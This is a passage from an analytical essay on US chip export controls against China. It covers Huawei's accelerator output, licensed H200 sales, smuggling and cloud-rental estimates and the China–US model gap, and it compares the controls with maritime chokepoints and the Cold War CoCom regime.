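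The range of possible outcomes is much wider by 2030. In an optimistic scenario, Chinese memory makers start 600,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of that year, and Huawei produces 12–18 million H100e. That is at least 12 times its 2028 output using Chinese memory, but only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### Buying, smuggling and renting

Foreign accelerators can make up for some of this shortage. The next table compares the main routes for obtaining them with Huawei's output, all measured in H100e. An H200 counts as one H100e because it has the same maximum computing power as an H100, although its memory is better.

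| Source | H100e | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output | 880,000 | 2026 |
| H20s bought legally | about 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 |
| H200s delivered to mainland China | tens of thousands | to November 2026 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Smuggled accelerators | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | to the end of 2025 |
| Computing power rented abroad | 670,000 to 9 million | capacity at one time |

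#### Licensed sales

Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on the H20, Nvidia's weaker accelerator for China, before the United States began requiring a licence to export it in April 2025. The H100e figure understates how useful these chips are, because the H20 has fast memory and is much better at running models than at training them. The United States allowed sales again that July, but the Chinese government then discouraged purchases.

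The same thing happened with the H200 on a larger scale. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to allow sales, and from January 2026 officials reviewed applications case by case. The rules capped Chinese shipments at half the number sold to American customers. By May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, but Nvidia had delivered none.

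China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, was reviewing every purchase. In August, ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each, and regulators steered most of the rest to Hong Kong. According to a calculation in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, 100,000 H200s need about 125 MW. At that rate, 600,000 would need 750 MW, more than the 581 MW combined capacity of Hong Kong's data centres.

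On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of that generation in the quarter to October, and about 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong. If those sales had included all 600,000, the average price would have been only $4,000, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of them.

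If Beijing admitted those chips, China would gain about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei will produce in all of 2026. China chose that part of the shortage to keep customers for its own chipmakers, so it doesn't count as a success for the American controls. The import block also weakens the case for treating domestic chipmakers' market share as a sign that the controls have failed, as is often done. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic products will take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, but that share can rise simply because imports have stopped.

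#### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100e of chips have been smuggled into China, roughly a third of all the AI computing power there. This figure combines two estimates. The first starts from known or alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which total 282,000 H100e, then allows for false allegations and assumes that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. Its median is 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of black-market vendors in China by the volume each probably sells, and its median is 700,000 H100e.

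Two alleged schemes make up nearly 90% of the listed cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Press investigations suggest that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported tens of thousands more chips than it has in its data centres. Most of the allegations in Epoch AI's list remain unproven in court. The detection rate is a guess influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and large schemes may well be easier to detect than small ones.

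Trade records offer some independent support for Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100e smuggled in total also falls well within Epoch AI's range.

#### Renting

Renting could give Chinese developers more computing capacity than any other route, but nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much they rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the 16 million H100e that large American cloud companies own and subtracts what American laboratories use. This leaves up to 9 million that Chinese customers could be using. The lower bound, 670,000, is about as large as Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling.

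The upper bound is hard to reconcile with estimates of China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two of them. The first adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and Western cloud access, for a total of about 2.7 million H100e. The second, based on how much computing power China's AI workloads need, is about 2.8 million. The analysts didn't share their numbers beforehand, but both estimates relied on a lot of guesswork.

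American rules long left Chinese companies able to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. In October 2023, BIS banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule left unclear whether the ban covered chips that Chinese customers only rented in a foreign data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

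On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s, far too few to train a leading model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so most of the effect won't appear before mid-February 2027.

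The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That would buy 4–6 million H100e, assuming chips with the average computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output at $40,000 each, Epoch AI's rough price for a B300. The true amount would be lower, because some of the revenue comes from networking equipment and not all the lost sales would have served Chinese users. Nvidia expects no loss, since other customers want the chips.

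Chinese companies also have less secure access to chips they rent abroad than to chips they hold in China. The American government can cut off rented access later, as it is now trying to do, but it can't recall a smuggled chip.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed models. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the estimate is a reasonable guide to the gap between China and the United States. But it relies on public tests, which may miss weaknesses in everyday use. It also covers only released models, and American laboratories may have better ones they haven't released.

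Four months is much less than the difference in computing power would suggest. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed to match a given model by two-thirds each year, an assumed rate. Then

delay in years = ln(leader's power ÷ follower's power) ÷ ln 3

A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power for training would match each of the leader's models about 25 months later. To be only four months behind, it would need 70% as much computing power as the leader.

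Part of the explanation is that national totals don't show how much computing power goes into one model. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI hardware serves users or belongs to companies that don't train leading models. A Chinese laboratory can devote more of its accelerators to training, even if its users have to wait. It can also train on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips and use domestic ones to answer users' questions.

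A follower also avoids much of the research that the leader had to do. American laboratories use computing power on experiments that fail, while their rivals can read published papers and copy what worked. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes far fewer resources than developing the same abilities independently. Distillation is more useful for catching up than for getting ahead.

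Chinese developers have also improved their methods. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's cheap, capable model to better memory management and synthetic data. Such methods don't remove the need for chips, because American laboratories can adopt them too and run them on more hardware.

Evidence of training on Chinese accelerators is still mixed. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascends and went back to Nvidia chips after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a run. According to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, DeepSeek's founder said in a leaked transcript, which the company hasn't confirmed, that he wanted 200,000 Huawei accelerators for a leading model and got 16,000. But Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim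 by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators.

### Serving the users

A developer pays once to train a model, but it needs more accelerators as the number of users grows. Distillation can produce a smaller model that is cheaper to run, but the developer still needs hardware to run it. A company with a tenth of its rival's capacity can serve about a tenth as many users with an equally efficient model.

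Chinese companies show signs of this shortage. According to the Asia Society commentary, demand after the release of Zhipu AI's GLM 4.7 model forced the company to limit new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of the earlier daily number. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Lower prices and a different market could explain much of the gap, so revenue is only indirect evidence of a shortage.

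Huawei's chips are better suited to serving models than their H100e scores suggest. A model first processes the user's question, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes its answer piece by piece, which depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. The Ascend 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 and, if Epoch AI's guess of $20,000 is right, half the price. In 2028, the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM would have 3.2% of the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's output, about three times the equivalent percentage for computing power.

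Open-weight models also let Chinese developers reach users without running the models for them. According to the Asia Society commentary, Chinese models account for nearly 30% of worldwide open-source AI use, and many of those users can run them on American chips. A shortage of accelerators therefore limits Chinese companies' earnings more than it limits how widely people use their models.

### Slow success or failure?

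CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls will work, but that most of their effect will come later. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. China could still gather enough of its accelerators in one place to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 GPUs. But if a single leading model needs millions of chips by 2030, a mixture of smuggled, modified and domestic accelerators won't be enough.

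CSIS may overestimate how easily China can concentrate its chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 for early 2028. The world's largest AI data centre already has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger. China could connect several sites, but training a model across them is harder than training it at one.

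The Asia Society commentary argues that the controls are already working, citing shortages at Chinese laboratories and their need to use worse hardware or rent it abroad. It supports keeping the controls until American AI products are established around the world. The commentary responds to the Asia Society's Paul Triolo, who argues that controls hurt American companies and speed up Chinese substitution. He has called for lifting the controls on memory and restricting only the most advanced chips.

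Chatham House expects that hardware controls alone will not slow Chinese AI. It argues that smuggling is widespread, that better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and that countries benefit from using AI widely as well as from having the best model. It proposes adding limits on large training runs, on access to advanced models and on cloud customers. The November rule on remote access partly limits cloud customers.

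These arguments imply different things for 2027–2030, though their authors don't spell out every prediction.

| | If controls work slowly | If controls have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | China falls further behind as training runs grow | China stays a few months behind or catches up |
| Training hardware | Chinese laboratories still want Nvidia chips for their largest runs | They train leading models on domestic chips |
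| Serving | Shortages continue and limit sales abroad | Efficient models and domestic chips end the shortages |

The evidence on chips supports the view that the controls are succeeding slowly. After four years of broad controls, Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and it would still be far behind in 2030 even in the optimistic scenario. The evidence on models supports Chatham House, because a four-month delay is a small benefit from controls that have lost the United States sales and goodwill. Chatham House's argument is weaker on serving models, because a method that reduces the number of chips needed helps both sides.

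The remote-access rule may be a better test than either side has had. If Chinese laboratories have depended on rented Nvidia chips, their models should fall further behind in late 2027 or 2028, provided officials enforce the rule and Beijing keeps refusing the H200. If the gap stays at about four months, efficient methods and domestic chips probably matter more than supporters of the controls believe.

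## Where the comparison with maritime chokepoints fails

The chip controls work slowly, like a distant blockade. But a company's monopoly differs from a strait, and a government that overlooks the differences can misjudge how long its control will last, who will enforce it and how much its rival will lose.

### A monopoly can end

Straits and the countries that depend on them have fixed locations. Naked Capitalism's *The Chokepoint* (2024) lists the Danish Straits, the Bosporus and Hormuz among the passages that give many countries their only access to the sea. Pipelines can carry some of the oil that usually goes through Hormuz, but ships from Kuwait have no other route to the open ocean.

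A toolmaker has a monopoly because it learned to make something that nobody else can make yet. Nikon and Canon led the lithography market until ASML overtook them in the early 2000s. The Diplomat's *Economic Statecraft and Supply Chains in the Asia Pacific* (2025) points out that a breakthrough can make any bottleneck obsolete, although vulnerabilities rarely disappear quickly. A government that treats ASML's position as permanent will see no drawback to using it, even if each use helps to end it.

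Farrell and Newman's theory looks for the hubs of a network, but a map of hubs can't show how long each one will last. A Copenhagen Business School study, *Weaponizing Interdependence & Global Value Chains* (2022), proposes value-chain analysis instead, which examines how the companies behind a product deal with one another. The study, which first appeared as a preprint without peer review, covers two chokepoints that the United States used against Huawei: design software and chipmaking equipment. It concludes that three things determine how long such a chokepoint lasts:

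- The type of link between companies. Some companies buy standard goods from whoever is cheapest. Others have "relational" links, in which supplier and customer solve problems together and share knowledge that is hard to write down. A newcomer finds it much harder to break into a relational link.
- The chain's polarity, or how many groups of companies have power over it. If there are several, a government that controls only one group needs help from the others.
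- Companies' interests, which depend on their place in the chain and on the controls themselves. A company that loses many customers to a ban has more reason to help people get around it.

*China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* (Fuller, 2021) reports that the leading design-software companies work with foundries early on each new process node, which gives them expertise that newcomers can't get. Their tools also cover the whole design process, from the first concept to the physical layout. A start-up can usually afford to develop only one good tool, and the leaders often buy the start-up. Chinese vendors sold just $77 million of design software in 2019.

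America's hold on chipmaking equipment was weaker. American toolmakers had 52% of the market in 2018, but Japanese companies competed, or might soon compete, in almost every category that the Americans dominated. Dutch and Japanese companies dominated lithography. The American industry's planners estimated that creating an advanced fab without American-made tools would take four to six years.

Fuller also argued that wider controls would give more Chinese and foreign companies a reason to help replace American technology. He expected the Biden administration to keep the controls narrow or loosen them, but it extended them to China's whole advanced chip industry in 2022. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch (2024) likewise argues that the controls encourage China to develop its own tools and buy more from third countries. Both accounts fit Chinese fabs' later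 shift to domestic equipment, although state policy also encouraged that shift.

Value-chain analysis is therefore better than a network map at explaining why one chokepoint is stronger than another, but it is less useful for predicting when a chokepoint will end. Fuller (2024) concedes in a later chapter on the same approach, published in *Technology and Economic Statecraft*, that the links between companies predict a chokepoint's durability well only in certain industries. The AI Futures Project's forecast at least gives dates that can be checked against later evidence.

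### A delivered machine keeps working

When a strait closes, a refinery that imports all its crude through it gets none the next month and has to run on its stocks. But a fab that can't buy another lithography machine still has all the machines it already bought.

Suppose a complete ban began when China had 300 immersion DUV machines, roughly its total in early 2026, and it would otherwise have kept buying 90 a year. It would have 77% of the machines it wanted after one year, 63% after two, and 53% after three, not counting machines it made itself or lost to wear. A tool ban therefore takes effect more gradually than the closure of a strait, and continued chip production in the first year would not show that the ban had failed.

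Resuming tool sales is also harder to undo than reopening a strait. Governments often relax a control for a few months as part of a bargain. If they reopen a strait and close it again, the other side keeps only the cargo that got through, whereas a year of tool sales might give it 90 machines that it can keep using for years. A government should therefore be much more reluctant to suspend a tool control as part of a bargain than a control on materials or finished chips.

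### Companies have to carry out the ban

A state can close a strait with its own navy, which loses no sales by doing so. To restrict chipmaking tools, it has to rely on the private companies that sell them, many of them in allied countries, and those companies lose revenue when sales stop. They usually obey the law, but they may look for ways to keep selling.

*A Chip War Made in Germany* (Germann, Rolf and colleagues, 2024) identified 11 German companies in parts of the chip supply chain where China had little or no capacity, and studied three of them closely.

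| Company | Main products for chipmakers | Ties to the US | China's share of sales | Response to US pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | Gases and chemicals | 64% of long-term assets | 13% | Invested in a new Chinese site and replaced many American components |
| Siemens | Design software | 43% of long-term assets | 12% | Kept two Chinese distributors until the US restricted them |
| SÜSS MicroTec | Mask aligners and mask cleaners | 15% of invested capital | about a third | Expanded in Taiwan and sought non-American suppliers |

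All three companies depended on American technology or facilities, so the United States could have forced them to comply. Merck and Siemens also made most of their money outside China. Germann and colleagues attribute the resistance to "secondary exposure". All three sell to Infineon, a German maker of car chips that earned 32% of its revenue in China in 2023. Infineon supplies a car industry that depends heavily on Chinese buyers and fears Chinese retaliation. A chemical company with modest Chinese sales may therefore avoid offending Beijing because Beijing could retaliate against Volkswagen.

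The study shows what the companies did more convincingly than why they did it. Siemens earns about €9 billion a year in China, 12% of its revenue, which is reason enough to protect its business there. Its dispute also concerned engineering software that Chinese distributors had resold to universities with military ties, rather than its chip-design tools. SÜSS said it was expanding in Taiwan because of demand from the AI boom, which is plausible.

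Germann and colleagues write that Japanese and South Korean companies complied more readily than the German ones, even though Japan sent a similar share of its chip-equipment exports to China in 2022 (29%, compared with Germany's 26%). The House Select Committee documented large sales by Tokyo Electron to restricted Chinese companies in 2024, which weakens this contrast.

American companies have also looked for ways around the controls. Fuller reports that in May 2020 the head of KLA, which makes inspection tools, told investors that the company might move more production to South-East Asia to avoid the controls. Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* notes that within about a month of tighter rules on accelerators, the press reported that Nvidia had sent Chinese customers samples of new chips designed to stay within the limits.

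A government can reduce this resistance if companies have other customers. Fuller predicted in 2021 that subsidised fabs in America, Europe and Asia would replace some Chinese demand and make controls easier for toolmakers to accept. ASML's full order book in 2026 supports his prediction for machine sales, though not for servicing.

### Several owners can block one another

A country can close the Strait of Hormuz without permission from whoever controls Gibraltar, but a chokepoint in the chip supply chain can depend on supplies from other countries. The United States can stop ASML from completing a machine by withholding its light source, and China could delay one by refusing an export licence for the rare earths in its magnets.

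More owners can make a ban stronger or weaker, depending on what they make. Suppose there are three suppliers, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing to sell. If they make three different essential parts, one refusal is enough, and the buyer is blocked with a probability of

1 − 0.2³ = 99%

If all three make the same part, the buyer needs only one willing seller, so the ban holds with a probability of only

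0.8³ = 51%

An EUV machine needs both its light source and its mirrors, so withholding either one is enough to block production of the machine. But a buyer who can't get an immersion machine from ASML can turn to Nikon, so the United States needs both the Netherlands and Japan for a ban on immersion machines.

In practice, suppliers and their governments don't decide independently, because each can threaten the others. An article in War on the Rocks compares America's hold on semiconductors with China's hold on rare earths by their durability, replaceability, precision, feedback and sustainability, and concludes that America's would do more damage and last longer. That seems right over ten years, but China's 2025 licensing requirements for rare earth exports stopped some car plants within weeks. According to The Diplomat, the two governments agreed in London that June to ease controls on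 both sides. A country with the longer-lasting monopoly can still lose a dispute if it runs short of something else first.

China could also revive its suspended extraterritorial rule, which, according to Trivium China's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching*, could restrict any product with Chinese content. A government that holds one essential monopoly can stop production, but it needs the cooperation of every other monopoly holder to keep production going. A government that confuses these two powers would overestimate how safely it can start a dispute.

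### Chips and knowledge are hard to see

Large ships on international voyages must carry transponders that broadcast their identity and position. Some crews switch them off, but radar and satellites can still find the ship. An EUV machine is about as hard to hide as one of these ships.

Accelerators, software and knowledge are much harder to track. A software vendor told Fuller that at least one restricted Chinese company had created a shell company, with no apparent link to itself, to get design software licences. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) cites American officials who say a buyer can set up such a company within days, while investigators may need years to expose it. It also cites interviews with students at Tsinghua University's chip school, who said they used American design software through back channels or special licences. Engineers who change jobs may carry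 the most valuable knowledge in their heads.

The number of intercepted shipments is a poor measure of export controls because it reflects little of the knowledge a rival gains by copying software or recruiting experienced staff. Officials may rely on it if they think of the controls as a patrol. A better measure is whether the rival can make something it couldn't make before, although by then it already has the knowledge.

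### Better methods reduce the need for chips

A country's need for oil or grain doesn't change much from month to month. The country can ration them or find substitutes, as Germany did with nitrates, but adjusting is usually slow and painful. The number of chips needed for an AI task, however, can fall quickly. If better methods cut it by two-thirds a year, the rate assumed earlier, a task that needs 27,000 accelerators today would need 1,000 three years from now.

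Denying a rival 90% of the accelerators it wants therefore doesn't deny it 90% of what AI can do. But better methods also help the country with more chips. Chip controls can only delay a rival from training a model with a particular dangerous ability, not prevent it permanently. They can remain useful for keeping the rival behind as long as the best models need more chips than it has.

A rival may also redesign the product. Dallas (2024), in *Rethinking Export Controls*, warns of "mirage" chokepoints, where a large market share gives less control than it seems to. He argues that market share is a good measure of control only if the supply chain is linear and the rival needs the final product to reach its goal. In the campaign against Huawei's 5G equipment, for example, the United States had a strong hold on advanced chips, but Huawei didn't need them for its base stations. Lind and Mastanduno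 cite an account in which Huawei lost access to 7 nm chips and built the stations with 28 nm chips instead.

Developers of the largest AI models have fewer ways around the limit. They can use older chips, but then they need more chips, more power and faster networks. Dallas's warning is therefore more serious for telecoms equipment and small AI models than for frontier training.

### No right of passage protects tool sales

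The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives ships of every country the right to pass through straits used for international navigation, and it forbids bordering states from suspending it. Countries sometimes dispute or break the rule, and it didn't keep ships safe in Hormuz in 2026. But when a state closes a strait to everyone, many other countries have a legal complaint and a common interest in reopening it.

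Buyers of chipmaking tools have no comparable right. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally restrict export bans, and in 2014 the WTO ruled against Chinese export quotas on rare earths, which China had defended as a conservation measure. But the rules let a government claim an exception for its essential security interests. China complained to the WTO about America's chip controls in December 2022, and the controls are still in force.

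A country that plans its industry around imported tools as if it had a right of passage is therefore taking a larger risk than it may realise. So is an American or European company that depends on Chinese minerals, because China can also claim that its export licences protect national security.

### CoCom as a closer precedent

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, is a better comparison than a strait. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to keep military technology, and civilian technology with military uses, from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty, but its members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods. Like today's controls, it depended on companies in several countries giving up sales of machines that a rival could use for years and try to copy. Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from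 it.

#### The lists grew

CoCom's members wanted to block military technology while letting ordinary trade continue. The two were hard to separate because the Soviet army could also use civilian technology. American presidents also used the controls to punish Soviet behaviour, and members of Congress publicised any sale that seemed to have helped the Soviet military. Officials learned that it was safer to restrict too much than too little. In the 1980s, the Defense Department still wanted to control personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

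American officials also turned to earlier stages of production. The Bucy Report, a 1976 government study, argued that they should worry less about finished products and more about the knowledge needed to design and make them. But knowledge and manufacturing tools have more civilian uses than a finished weapon. The report even said ordinary computers should be controlled because they would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.

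Today's controls have expanded in a similar way, from particular companies to accelerators, tools, memory and now servicing. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, promised a "small yard" of restricted technology with a "high fence" around it. A former official in the same administration told Lind and Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard." This expansion is a particular problem for the maritime argument, because a policy of controlling the approaches encourages officials to restrict an earlier stage of the supply chain whenever a rival finds a way through.

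#### Technology leaked

The Soviet Union had about 1,000 KGB agents working to steal foreign technology by the early 1980s. The US Defense Department estimated that Soviet acquisitions cut America's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway also sold the Soviets restricted, advanced milling equipment that was used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba refused at first, but agreed when it learned that French companies were selling similar machines.

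CoCom's members could also ask for exceptions, and these reached thousands a year in the 1970s. Under one, an American company sold the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve missile guidance.

Leaks like these matter less when a rival needs large quantities. A few milling machines could make propellers for many submarines, but a few smuggled accelerators can't train a leading AI model. Lind and Mastanduno's example of Chinese military laboratories obtaining restricted chips shows that the controls leak, but not how much AI capacity China gained. Epoch AI's estimate is better evidence that smuggling has become large enough to matter. There is no public evidence that anyone has smuggled a complete EUV machine into China.

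#### Allies quarrelled

The worst dispute began after Poland declared martial law in 1981. European governments were helping the Soviet Union build a gas pipeline, and the United States tried to stop them by extending its sanctions to foreign companies. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts.

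The Dutch government's objections to the MATCH Act resemble that quarrel. Companies can also respond to extraterritorial rules by removing American parts from their products. Lind and Mastanduno link this practice to a fall in American companies' share of the satellite market, from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005. Chip tools would be harder to redesign, but SÜSS's search for new suppliers shows that some companies are trying.

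#### How much CoCom achieved

Historians still can't separate CoCom's effects from the effects of the Soviet economy. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet imports of technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. A Pentagon official who had run the export controls estimated in 1978 that they contributed to an American lead in electronics of about two to five years.

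Lind and Mastanduno treat CoCom as a warning, but a lead as long as the West's under CoCom would satisfy many supporters of the chip controls. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, a country two years behind has about a sixth of the leader's computing power, and one five years behind has about a hundredth. The disagreement is partly about the goal. A lead in AI wouldn't stop China from being a dangerous military rival, just as CoCom didn't stop the Soviet Union from being one.

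#### Where this comparison fails too

China is a harder target than the Soviet Union was. Soviet factory managers had to meet quotas and gained little by adopting new technology. In one case, they made British suppliers of chemical equipment spell out how to turn a valve. Chinese companies compete for customers and have become world leaders in batteries and solar panels. China is also a far more important trading partner for the countries that supply the technology. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can retaliate by withholding minerals.

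The technology is harder to copy, however. The Soviets could use a milling machine for years with their own operators, but an EUV machine depends on a continuing supply of parts and expert service. Dallas argues that long-term innovation now depends more on partnerships between companies than on access to particular products. During the Cold War, large companies did more of the work themselves. If he is right, a stolen machine is probably worth less today, and controlling engineering support may do more damage than adding products to the control list.

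Lind and Mastanduno advise against creating a new CoCom because a formal organisation would force allies to choose between America and China, and some might refuse. But they also report that Chinese companies stockpiled tools in the months between America's announcements and those of its allies. A permanent committee whose members acted on the same date would have closed that gap. The better choice depends on whether allies would join, and the Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act suggests that they would resist any body that Washington controlled.

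### What survives of the maritime idea

Concentration does give leverage. In April 2018, the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American chips. The ban threatened the company's survival, and ZTE settled within months. Huawei lasted much longer because it could design its own chips and had time to prepare. CNAS (2023) argued that semiconductors show how hard it is for countries to weaponize supply chains. The ZTE case shows that it can be easy against an unprepared target, but a government can't count on the next target being unprepared.

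Working around a chip chokepoint also takes time, even for a rival with money and a clear goal, as China's long effort to build an EUV machine shows. Lind and Mastanduno say that chokepoint controls work best in the short term, before the target adapts. This is truer of controls on finished chips than of controls on lithography machines, which take longer to have an effect.

The campaign against Huawei also supports the advice to take position before a crisis. In May 2019, the United States restricted sales to Huawei, but Fuller explains that the rules didn't cover American-designed chips made abroad. Qualcomm could design a chip in America, have TSMC make it in Taiwan and legally sell it to Huawei. TSMC could also keep making Huawei's own designs. American officials needed more than a year to close these gaps, and Huawei used the time to order chips from TSMC in bulk. By September 2020,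 when the new rules took full effect, it had enough of some chips to last up to 18 months. Officials may discover gaps in their legal authority, their allies' rules or their knowledge of the supply chain only after a ban begins, whereas a navy can see beforehand whether its ships are in position.
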